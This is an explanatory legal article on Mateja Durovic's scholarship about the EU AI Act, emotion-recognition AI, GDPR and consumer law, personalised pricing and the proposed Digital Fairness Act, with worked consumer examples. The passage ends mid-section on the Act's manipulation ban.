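# Mateja Durovic on the EU AI Act and consumer protection

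## Durovic's writings and the laws they assess

Mateja Durovic (Đurović in Serbian, born in Belgrade in 1984) is a scholar of European consumer and contract law and a judge of the European Court of Human Rights. According to the court's profile, *Mateja Đurović*, he taught at King's College London from 2017 and joined the court on 16 September 2024, after the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elected him for nine years in respect of Serbia. King's College London's page, *Professor Mateja Durovic*, still lists him as Professor of Law and Technology and director of its Centre for Digital Law, and notes that he is currently serving as a judge.

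Since 2021 Durovic has written, alone and with co-authors, about whether EU law protects consumers who deal with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI systems, in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and an amending law followed in July 2026. A criticism from 2021 may therefore concern a clause that no longer exists.

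### Four texts and three stages of the Act

Durovic's assessment of the Act is spread over one journal article and three book chapters.

- Durovic and Watson (2021), in *Nothing to Be Happy about*, examine AI that detects consumers' emotions and responds to them. Jonathon Watson was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The article appeared in the journal *J*.
- Durovic and Watson's *AI, Consumer Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) stays with emotion-reading AI. It is chapter 19 of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*.
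- Durovic's *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law* (2024), which he wrote alone, turns to what the consumer law already in force can do about AI.
- "Consumer protection in light of the new AI Act" (2025), which he wrote with Dacoronias-Marina, takes up the adopted Act. It belongs to a volume that Vera Lúcia Raposo edited, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, whose publisher describes it as a study of the Act "in its final form".

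The 2021 and 2022 texts concern the Commission's draft. The 2024 chapter came out online on 21 October 2024, almost three months after the Act entered into force. However, the editors of *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*, DiMatteo, Poncibò and Howells (2024), added a statement that the EU had adopted the Act while the book was in production. They judged that the book's analysis remained relevant, but referred readers to the final text because several contentious points had changed, including the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems and the disclosure duties. Durovic's comments on the AI Act in the chapter are therefore best read as comments on a bill. His account of consumer law is not outdated in this way, because the Act left the main consumer directives in force.

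Only the 2025 chapter deals with the Act as adopted, and it predates the July 2026 amendments, which postponed a large part of the Act and added a new ban.

### Consumer law and product safety law

Two kinds of law can apply to the same purchase, and they work in different ways.

Consumer law governs dealings between traders and people who buy for private purposes. In their preface, DiMatteo, Poncibò and Howells give the usual reason for it, which is that ordinary consumers have less bargaining power and less information than businesses. The law makes up for this by putting duties on the trader and giving claims to the buyer. If a shop sells a defective phone, the buyer can demand a repair or a replacement, and can sue if the shop refuses. Other rules apply before the sale. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) bans misleading and aggressive conduct by traders, and the Consumer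 Rights Directive requires a trader who personalises a price by automated decision-making to tell the buyer. The consumer lawyer Suzuki-Klasen (2026) points out in *Can we CREATe a Pro-Consumer AI Regulation?* that such protections apply whatever the risk level of the AI system involved.

Under product safety law, a manufacturer must design a product to meet set requirements and document that it does before selling it. Public authorities inspect products on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn from sale. These rules are meant to benefit the buyer, but the buyer has no part in the procedure and usually gets no legal claim from it.

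The AI Act mostly follows the second model. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, calls it a "risk-based product regulation" in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). BEUC is an umbrella group of more than 40 national bodies, and Durovic has worked for it as a consultant. The Act imposes duties on the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses the system professionally. The consumer is neither, and Suzuki-Klasen notes that the Act's stated aims do not explicitly mention consumers.

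If a bank uses a technology company's credit-scoring software to assess a loan application, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require the company to check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, supply instructions for use, and design the software so that a human can oversee it. The instructions go to the bank, not the applicant. If the company fails to check its data, a market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products already on sale) can take action against it. A rejected applicant who wants a new decision or compensation must rely mainly on other law, such as the rules on consumer credit, discrimination and personal data. The Act does give individuals a few rights, which the 2025 chapter discusses.

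The division is not perfectly clean, since public authorities enforce consumer law too. But the newest ban in the Act shows how far its product safety approach extends. In July 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks this ban if its system is intended to generate such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Providers are thus judged on design and precaution, much as the maker of a power tool without a guard would be. The recitals leave the depicted person's remedies under national law unchanged.

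### The Act's risk classes

The Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels, from unacceptable risk to minimal or no risk, with lighter duties at each lower level.

The top class consists of the nine practices that Article 5 now prohibits. Several concern policing, workplaces, schools or biometric databases and have little to do with shopping. The bans closest to consumer law cover harmful manipulation and deception, and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. An example would be a sales system that identifies people in financial distress and uses that distress to push them into ruinous loans. Article 5 also prohibits consumer apps that "undress" photographs of real people.

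High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must first meet the technical and organisational requirements. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the deadline now depends on which one applies.

An AI system can count as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. Credit scoring is the standard consumer example. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC also counts the pricing of life and health insurance among the uses under stricter rules. A listed system is not always high-risk, since Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude from its own assessment that the system poses no significant risk.

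AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include those on toys, medical devices and gas appliances. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to one that its provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. Functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance do not count. For example, AI that shuts off a boiler's gas supply when it detects a leak would have a safety function, but AI that learns when the household gets up and warms the house in time would not.

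The next tier down covers systems with disclosure duties under Article 50. A shop's customer service chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. The Croatian news site tportal, in *AI Act kreće u primjenu* (2026), identified this as the change that users would notice at once when the duties began to apply in August. Beyond this disclosure, the Act requires little of an ordinary shop chatbot. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes. Deployers must also tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system, which infers emotions or intentions from biometric data.

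All other AI systems fall into the last class, for which the Act sets no requirements of this kind. A streaming service's film recommendations would normally belong here. The Commission considers that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Systems in this class remain subject to consumer and data protection law, and Article 5 would still apply to a recommendation system that became harmfully manipulative.

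The classes depend more on how a technology is used than on the technology itself, and they can overlap. Emotion recognition, the subject of much of Durovic's early work, is an example. In principle, the Act bans it in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, it is on the Commission's list of high-risk uses and also triggers the duty to inform the people affected. A shop that scans its customers' faces for signs of interest is therefore in a different legal position from an employer who does the same to staff, even if both use the same software.

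General-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and many other products, fall outside this scheme. Their providers have separate duties.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. Under the original timetable, most of it would have applied from 2 August 2026, two years after entry into force, and the last rules a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this timetable. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules for credit scoring and the other listed uses were due to start.

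The legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards on how providers should comply were late, and so were the national bodies that supervise and assess high-risk systems. According to the recitals, this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
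|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy") and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
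| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The transition period that ended on 2 December 2026 applied to certain providers whose content-generating systems were on the market before August. The Omnibus delayed the two high-risk dates the most, by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. It also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI knowledge, but now they must only take measures to support it.

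In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC objected that the law delays key provisions, opens loopholes in the AI Act's scope and leaves consumers less safe online.

The Act's bans and disclosure duties now apply, but its most detailed requirements, those for high-risk systems, do not. A bank that uses an algorithm to reject a loan applicant in December 2026 does not yet have to meet those requirements, and for another year the applicant's protection will come almost entirely from consumer and data protection law that predates the Act.

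## 2021 to 2022: the draft Act and AI that reads consumers' emotions

The Commission's draft Act of April 2021 contained rules on systems that recognise emotions. Durovic and Watson used those rules to judge how far the EU considers emotions worth protecting. They found the draft inadequate, and they also saw serious gaps in existing data protection and consumer law.

### What emotion AI does

"Emotion AI" is software that infers how people feel and responds to it. Research on it goes back to the 1990s, when computer scientist Rosalind Picard introduced the term "affective computing". The software most often analyses the face and voice, but Durovic and Watson list many other signals, including the words people use, their gaze, gait and heart rate, and how hard they press on a device. Its inferences, which can be wrong, are based on statistical similarities between these signals and a particular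 feeling, and may also take into account the user's location or even the weather.

The article describes several consumer uses. On customer service hotlines, voice analysis can identify angry callers and redirect them to a human agent, who receives live advice on handling the conversation. Cars with suitable sensors can respond to a tired or aggressive driver. Voice assistants and streaming services can recommend content to suit the user's mood. A device called BioEssence infers its wearer's state from heart and breathing rates and releases a calming or uplifting scent.

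Durovic and Watson accept that products that read consumers' emotions can improve people's lives. They acknowledge considerable doubt about the technology's accuracy, especially when it reads faces, but do not think lawmakers can ignore it for that reason, because companies can draw on more and more kinds of data.

Attempts to make the systems more accurate can also make them more intrusive. A smile does not always mean happiness, so a system may need to know where someone is and what they are doing to interpret it. Some products only work if they monitor the user continuously. People who are watched this way may change how they behave or censor themselves. Since emotions strongly influence decisions, a company that knows a customer's mood can use it to target an advertisement or set a price.

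### Emotions under the GDPR

In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that classed emotions, along with medical conditions, sexual preferences and political views, as "highly sensitive information". Durovic and Watson judge the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, by that standard and find that it falls short.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If a shop-window camera estimates the mood of passers-by and the data cannot be traced to anyone, the GDPR does not apply. Even when a recording of a customer's voice is clearly personal data, lawyers disagree about how far the inference "this customer is sad" is too, and so about what rights the customer has over it.

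Even when the data are personal, the stricter rules of Article 9 may not apply. Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, such as data on health or political opinions, unless a particular condition is met, for example the person's explicit consent. Emotions are not on the list. Durovic and Watson consider two ways of bringing them in:

- Biometric data are on the list, and the term can cover a person's face, voice, gait or typing. However, Article 9 covers them only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. A voice assistant that checks who is speaking would meet this condition, but one that analyses the same voice for sadness would not.
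- Health data are also on the list, and before the GDPR the notion included "emotional capacity". Durovic and Watson think that putting emotions in general under this heading may stretch it too far.

They would prefer to amend Article 9(1) so that it names emotions. They also find it ironic that data protection, which is supposed to let people choose which sides of their personality they show to others, gives no additional protection to emotions, which people often cannot control.

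The ordinary GDPR rules still protect emotion data that count as personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that an interference with privacy does not depend on how sensitive the information is. But emotion data lack the extra protection that sensitive data normally receive. Their legal status was still unsettled four years later. In *To Regulate or to Be Regulated*, an outline of research at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, Uğuz (2025) notes that emotion data do not always count as personal data, let alone as a special category.

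### What the 2021 draft offered

Like the adopted Act, the draft tied its definition of an emotion recognition system to biometric data. Durovic and Watson objected that this left out other kinds of data that can reveal a mood, as well as data that cannot be used to identify the person. The draft thus repeated the weakness they had found in the GDPR.

The draft Act's list of high-risk systems included emotion detection by the police and by migration, asylum and border authorities. It offered consumers much less protection. The list included credit scoring, without mentioning emotions. It omitted insurance, although insurers might use emotion recognition to judge whether a customer is lying about a claim. A toy that reads emotions could be high-risk if product law required an outside body to assess it, but virtual assistants were not high-risk.

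Only the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system was in operation remained. Durovic and Watson thought "transparency" was an exaggerated name for this duty, because people would not learn whether the system was analysing their walk or their gaze. The draft required fuller information about a system's capabilities and limitations only for high-risk systems, and only for the "user". This was the draft's term for what the Act now calls the deployer, and it did not cover consumers.

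One concern in the article is that a company could encourage "retail therapy" when its software infers that someone is sad. For example, a voice assistant that a company runs as an online service might infer from a customer's tone of voice that she is sad, and suggest that she buy new headphones.

1. The assistant is an emotion recognition system if the voice data allow the company to identify her. If it relies on what she says, or on the sad songs she has been playing, it is not.
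2. The bans on manipulation probably do not help her, because they require physical or psychological harm and she has only spent money.
3. The assistant is not high-risk, so the technical and organisational requirements do not apply.
4. The company must tell her that emotion recognition is in operation. A general notice when she first uses the assistant would probably be enough, and she need not learn that her mood prompted the suggestion.

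If the assistant uses only her words, the company does not even have to give her the notice. Durovic and Watson judged the draft unsuitable for closing the gaps in existing law because its main protection for consumers was this short notice, which a company could avoid giving by using a different kind of data.

### What consumer law could add

Consumer law has an advantage here because its information duties do not depend on the system's risk class or the type of data. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, traders must tell buyers about a product's main characteristics and functionality before they buy. Durovic and Watson suggest that this could include telling them that a product detects emotions and whether it works without doing so. Traders might also need to provide information about accuracy. If the company later adds emotion detection through a software update, the Digital Content Directive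 requires it to clearly tell consumers about the change. The article also takes up a proposal for notices on the box, so that buyers can consider the privacy implications before they pay.

In the example, the customer could then find out before buying a smart speaker that its assistant monitors her mood, even if only through her choice of words. But this is Durovic and Watson's interpretation of broadly worded duties, none of which mentions emotions, and they are themselves cautious about the approach. Traders already have to provide so much information that the important parts get lost, and a notice at the time of purchase does little for someone who receives a well-timed suggestion months later.

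The 2022 chapter, *AI, Consumer Data Protection and Privacy*, gives consumer law a larger role. According to its summary, the status of emotions in data protection law is unclear, and the chapter focuses on how consumer law could reduce the imbalance of power and information so that emotion AI serves consumers' needs. The information duties above mainly address the imbalance of information. Reducing the imbalance of power also requires limits on how a trader may use its knowledge of a customer's mood, which fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

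### What the adopted Act changed

The objection about high-risk systems was the most successful. Annex III of the adopted Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, whoever uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to transfer them to a human agent, which is almost identical to the hotline in the 2021 article. A smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood is also high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A car that responds to its driver's anger would probably be high-risk too, but software that detects drowsiness in drivers is not, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

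There is some doubt whether every such system is high-risk. The draft guidelines leave open the possibility of an exemption under Article 6(3), but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe all emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The difference may not matter much in practice, because systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, and software that assesses an individual customer's mood will often profile that customer. The postponement of the high-risk requirements to December 2027 has a greater practical effect.

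The draft did not include the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which is Article 5(1)(f) of the Act and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban does little for consumers, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, show. It stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger but not its customers'. A language-learning app may read the emotions of someone who uses it privately, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

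Marketing is also outside the ban. The guidelines expressly mention voice assistants, personalised advertising and "intelligent billboards", although the separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation could still apply to them. The ban covers only work and education because of the imbalance of power there. Durovic and Watson saw an imbalance between companies and consumers too, but a shopper can usually leave a shop more easily than an employee can leave a job. That argument is weaker for a device already in the customer's home.

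The definition of biometric data has only partly improved. It no longer requires that the data allow unique identification, so the call centre's system counts whether or not it is meant to identify the caller. But the data must still be personal data, and an emotion recognition system must still work from biometric data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, biometric data includes how a person types but not what they write. The Act's rules on emotion recognition therefore apply if a shop's chatbot infers that a customer is sad from the rhythm of her typing, but not if it infers this from her telling it that she has had an awful week.

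This is the most important remaining objection, and it has probably grown more important since 2021, because people now write to chatbots about personal matters. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines that language-based AI companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, though a companion that analyses its user's voice or face might be. As a result, a watch that measures the wearer's heart rate and suggests ways to feel better is subject to stricter rules than a text-based companion that infers the same mood from conversation.

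The table returns to the assistant that suggested the headphones.

| | 2021 draft, tone of voice | Adopted Act, tone of voice | Adopted Act, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned as emotion recognition? | No | No | No |
| High-risk as emotion recognition? | No | Yes in general, with requirements from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Notice of emotion recognition required? | Yes, if the data allow identification | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No |

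The required notice still contains little information. Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, by the time of first exposure. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines allow them to do so in writing, by a standard icon or orally. They need not explain why they use the system, although data protection law may require them to disclose that separately. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up shown before a computer game, indicating that the game records the player's face to capture emotions. That would tell players what kind of data the system uses, as Durovic and Watson wanted, but the guidelines do not list this among the things a notice must contain. A notice also gives people no way to refuse, although the 2021 article concluded that consumers must be able to choose whether to interact "emotionally" with technology.

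The Act did not settle the status of emotions under the GDPR either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that the GDPR keeps its own, narrower definition of biometric data, so analysing the customer's voice for sadness still does not by itself bring the data under the biometric category in Article 9.

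## 2024: what existing consumer law can do about AI

In *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law*, Durovic turns from emotion AI and a draft law to AI in general and the laws that already bind traders. In the chapter's published summary, he calls AI a particular challenge for consumer law. He argues that consumer law should be technologically neutral, meaning that it must protect consumers to the same level whatever technology a trader uses. He adds that nobody should see consumer law as an obstacle to innovation, and that the right balance between the two is still hard to find.

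According to a second-hand account of the chapter in Suzuki-Klasen's 2026 post, Durovic sees benefits for consumers because algorithms save them time and AI can lower transaction costs and prices and improve quality. But digital assistants collect a lot of data, partly through microphones that are always on. AI can also reproduce biases in its training data, and people who suffer discrimination as a result may feel isolated or misunderstood.

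Durovic also expects AI to widen the information gap between traders and consumers, because it acts partly on its own, has random elements and does not explain its decisions. A trader can manipulate consumers by the way it frames their options, without coercing them. If this keeps happening, consumers lose some of their freedom to choose.

### How the existing laws apply

Consumer law regulates the trader's conduct, so it usually makes no difference whether an employee or a piece of software produced an offer.

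The **Unfair Commercial Practices Directive** (UCPD), *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something, at what price, or whether to keep it. A practice can mislead through false information, through correct information presented deceptively, or by leaving out something important. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. "Undue influence" means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone. Courts normally ask how the practice would affect an average consumer, but the directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair.

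A practice can be misleading even if it is not deliberate, so a shop that publishes a false product description cannot defend itself by saying that a chatbot wrote it.

The original directive left individual remedies to national law. The recitals of *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019), which amended it, describe those remedies as insufficient. Since May 2022, Article 11a has entitled consumers harmed by an unfair practice to proportionate and effective remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Member states still set the conditions for these remedies.

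Under Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive, online traders must tell consumers before a purchase if the price was personalised by automated means. They need not reveal which data they used or what other customers pay. The duty does not cover prices that change for everyone with demand.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. This could help a subscriber whose contract lets an algorithm raise the fee at will. It rarely helps consumers challenge the price they first agreed to, because courts cannot review the fairness of a price stated in plain language.

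Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Even where the GDPR allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR.

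None of these laws requires traders to tell consumers about every use of AI. Suzuki-Klasen points to this gap and cites Durovic's chapter on how difficult it is to apply the existing information duties to AI.

### Example: a personalised price and a false countdown

A woman's washing machine breaks down, and she visits an online shop several times in one evening. The shop's software infers from her behaviour that she needs a replacement quickly and will pay more for it. Without telling her that it personalises prices, the shop offers her a machine for €549, with a timer showing that the price expires in ten minutes. She buys it. The next day she finds the same machine at the same price, with the timer running again. She then learns that her neighbour bought one for €499 on the evening she bought hers.

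| Claim | What she would have to prove | What she could get |
|---|---|---|
| False countdown (UCPD blacklist) | The offer did not really expire, and the timer served to rush her; for compensation, also the harm it caused | Compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, depending on national law |
| Undisclosed personalised price (Consumer Rights Directive and UCPD) | Software set the price for her personally; for a UCPD remedy, also that the missing notice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision | The same UCPD remedies |
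| Undue influence (UCPD) | The shop exploited a position of power and significantly limited her ability to make an informed decision | The same UCPD remedies |
| Unlawful profiling (GDPR, Article 82) | A breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them | Compensation |
| Withdrawal from an online purchase (Consumer Rights Directive) | Nothing, if she acts within 14 days | A refund when she returns the machine |

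Her strongest claim is about the countdown. The blacklist includes false statements that an offer will last only a very short time, so she doesn't have to show how an average consumer would have reacted. Screenshots from the two days would be good evidence. Her loss is harder to prove. She would say that she would have shopped around without the timer and paid €499, and the shop would reply that she needed a washing machine that evening anyway.

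The claim about the price has a different weakness. Her neighbour's receipt proves that the two prices differed, but not why. The shop might have lowered the price for everyone an hour later. The Consumer Rights Directive requires the trader to prove that it gave the necessary information, but she would probably first have to show that the price was personalised, and the evidence for that is on the shop's servers. She can use the GDPR to request the personal data the shop holds about her. However, the GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if the decision falls under Article 22, and an extra €50 on a washing machine is probably not significant enough to qualify.

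She would also struggle to prove undue influence. A court considers, among other factors, whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A broken washing machine is unlikely to qualify. The same problem could arise for the customer in the previous section whose voice assistant detected that she was sad and suggested headphones. A recent bereavement would make a stronger case, although the shop might argue that it did not know about the bereavement because only its software had inferred it.

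The GDPR claim depends on how the shop obtained and used her data. If it relied on her consent, it must be able to show that she gave it. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that to get compensation, she must show damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious.

Withdrawal is the easiest option, but it leaves her without a washing machine and does not entitle her to buy one for €499. Few people would go to court over €50. A consumer organisation can bring a representative action for many buyers at once, but this is harder to organise when each buyer saw a different price without knowing it.

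### Do the same rules give the same protection?

The ban on false countdowns works the same way whether a shop assistant, a simple script or an AI system makes the claim, because the customer can see the claim and check it.

A customer who is offered a personalised price online sees only her own offer, and nothing about it indicates that other people pay less. In a shop with price tags, she would notice if she had to pay more than the tag says. She has the same rights online but is less likely to discover that she can use them.

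The average-consumer test can also be less effective when offers are personalised. It suits an advertisement that everyone sees, but an offer that software has designed around one person's weaknesses might not influence an average consumer, and could pass the test for that reason. BEUC's *EU Consumer Protection* (2021) includes a study that evaluates the shortcomings of the directive's average-consumer and vulnerable-consumer standards when businesses profile people and influence their behaviour.

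The directive provides for vulnerable groups, and the European Commission interprets this broadly in its 2021 guidance. According to the law firm Wiggin (2022), the Commission treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational" and accepts that personalised persuasion can be manipulative and therefore unfair. This interpretation would help the customer with the broken washing machine, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

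Unchanged rules therefore do not always preserve the same level of protection. Durovic's summary emphasises the level of protection. Read this way, neutrality allows new rules for particular technologies and may even require them. The duty to disclose personalised prices is already such a rule. It applies to software but not to a market trader who quotes a higher price after seeing a customer's expensive coat. The difference makes sense if the aim is to give online buyers information they could have obtained more easily at a market stall.

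How far such rules should go depends on how consumer protection is balanced against innovation, which the summary leaves open. Requiring a shop to display a notice costs little. A ban on personalised prices would protect the woman in the example, but it would also end personalised discounts, and lower prices are among the benefits Durovic expects from AI. Howells (2024) gives more weight to consumer protection in *AI and Consumers*, the opening chapter of the same handbook, and warns against sacrificing hard-won consumer rights to technological development.

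### New rules or better enforcement

Many businesses argue that the EU should enforce the law it has. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing law already addresses the harms in question. Three retail associations took a more moderate position in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calling for effective enforcement and for new rules only where there are genuine gaps.

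This argument has some force for "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure people into decisions. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists several provisions of the UCPD and the GDPR that already apply to them. Yet *Dark Patterns* (Anderson and Johnson, 2023) reports that when consumer authorities checked 399 retail websites, they found manipulative practices on nearly 40 percent. One of the practices they looked for, false countdowns, had been on the blacklist for years, and a second ban on it would achieve little if nobody enforced the first.

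In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but argues that regulators have achieved little because they must first prove through complex legal assessments that a design is unfair. Clear bans would spare them this work. This is a good argument for banning dark patterns that the blacklist does not yet cover, but it does not apply to false countdowns, which are already on the list.

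The case for new rules is stronger for personalised prices. Even if the current law were perfectly enforced, the woman would be told that the shop had personalised her price, but she could still have to pay €549. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC asked the EU to restrict personalised pricing, have traders switch off personalised offers by default and adjust the burden of proof in consumers' favour. Adjusting the burden of proof could make a large difference in the example, because the shop could show how its software set the price much more easily than she could. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, recommended filling gaps in the law while simplifying the rest.

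### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. According to the explanatory memorandum, a review of consumer law had found that the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive were still relevant and necessary, but had gaps and legal uncertainties. The proposal would repeal the UCPD and move its substance, including the tests and the blacklist, into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on dark patterns, unfair personalisation, addictive design and other digital practices.

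Several of the changes would affect the washing machine shop:

- **Interfaces.** Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the blacklist would gain ten digital dark patterns. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new one would cover every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.
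- **Prices.** Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out.
- **Remedies.** A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. A buyer would not have to prove separately that the practice was likely to influence an average consumer.
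- **Fines.** Under an accompanying proposal, the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The woman's claim about the countdown would change little because the ban already exists, but the shop might be more likely to be punished if it operated across the EU. Her higher price would probably remain lawful if the shop disclosed it. She is an adult, and the shop could deny knowing that she was vulnerable.

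Much would depend on what "vulnerable" means. The UCPD refers to infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would add misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical of the new test, pointing out that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure may change how people respond to a trader. Software can detect and exploit such states long before they amount to a grave misfortune, so the higher threshold would exclude many of the situations in which personalisation is most useful to a trader.

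The proposal would also give consumers a right to reach a human in customer service and clear rights when an AI agent buys something for them, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Article 17 recognises that certain AI interactions, like autoplay and endless scrolling, can encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the article mostly requires companies to provide an off switch, leaving users to disable the features themselves. The Commission had considered switching such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models.

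The Commission says it aims to give consumers the same high level of protection online as offline, which is close to Durovic's principle. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal as a whole respects technological neutrality, but they find that it falls short on one point because it lets the Commission update only the digital part of the blacklist on its own. The Commission could therefore respond quickly to a new trick on a website but not to its equivalent in a physical shop. Sibony and colleagues would extend the power to the entire list.

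BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal. But Parliament and the Council have yet to negotiate it, and its rules would apply only twelve months after it enters into force. Until then, a customer who suspects that an algorithm raised her price must find the evidence herself and rely on the UCPD and the other existing laws.

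## 2025 to 2026: the adopted Act's risk classes, bans, disclosure duties and remedies

Durovic returned to the AI Act after its adoption, in the 2025 chapter with Dacoronias-Marina in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*. The chapter's subtitle refers to emotional AI, consumer trust and the EU's response, so it continues the work on emotion AI that Durovic began with Watson. The chapter is behind a paywall, and the book's public description does not summarise its conclusions. The judgements below therefore rest on the Act itself and on the work of other lawyers, not on the chapter.

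### Consumer uses outside the high-risk list

The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but leaves out most uses of AI in online shops. Personalised prices, targeted advertising, product recommendations and sales chatbots are not on the list unless they also use emotion recognition. The list covers software that sets the price of life insurance, but not similar software that sets the price of car insurance.

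In *AI and Consumers*, Howells observes that consumer applications are not on the high-risk register, although one can imagine a self-driving car or an AI toy becoming lethal. This goes a little too far for the adopted Act, because credit scoring is a consumer application and is classed as high-risk, and some AI toys can be high-risk too. Self-driving cars, however, come under vehicle safety law, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products of that kind, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

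Suzuki-Klasen takes from Howells the broader objection that medium- and low-risk systems can also harm consumers. Howells expects AI to affect consumers most in advertising and marketing, which are almost entirely outside the list. Small losses can also add up. If a recommendation system steers ten million customers towards more expensive products, costing each of them €5 a year, together they lose €50 million a year.

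The objection is sound, but a longer high-risk list would do little to address it. A recommendation system could meet every requirement on data quality, accuracy and human oversight and still steer customers towards expensive products. Rules on how traders may treat customers, such as the UCPD, address that problem more directly.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 can reach a sales system that the high-risk rules miss. Two of its bans are relevant here.

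Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation. It has three elements:

- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Howells notes that the Act does not define "subliminal", which makes the word difficult to apply.
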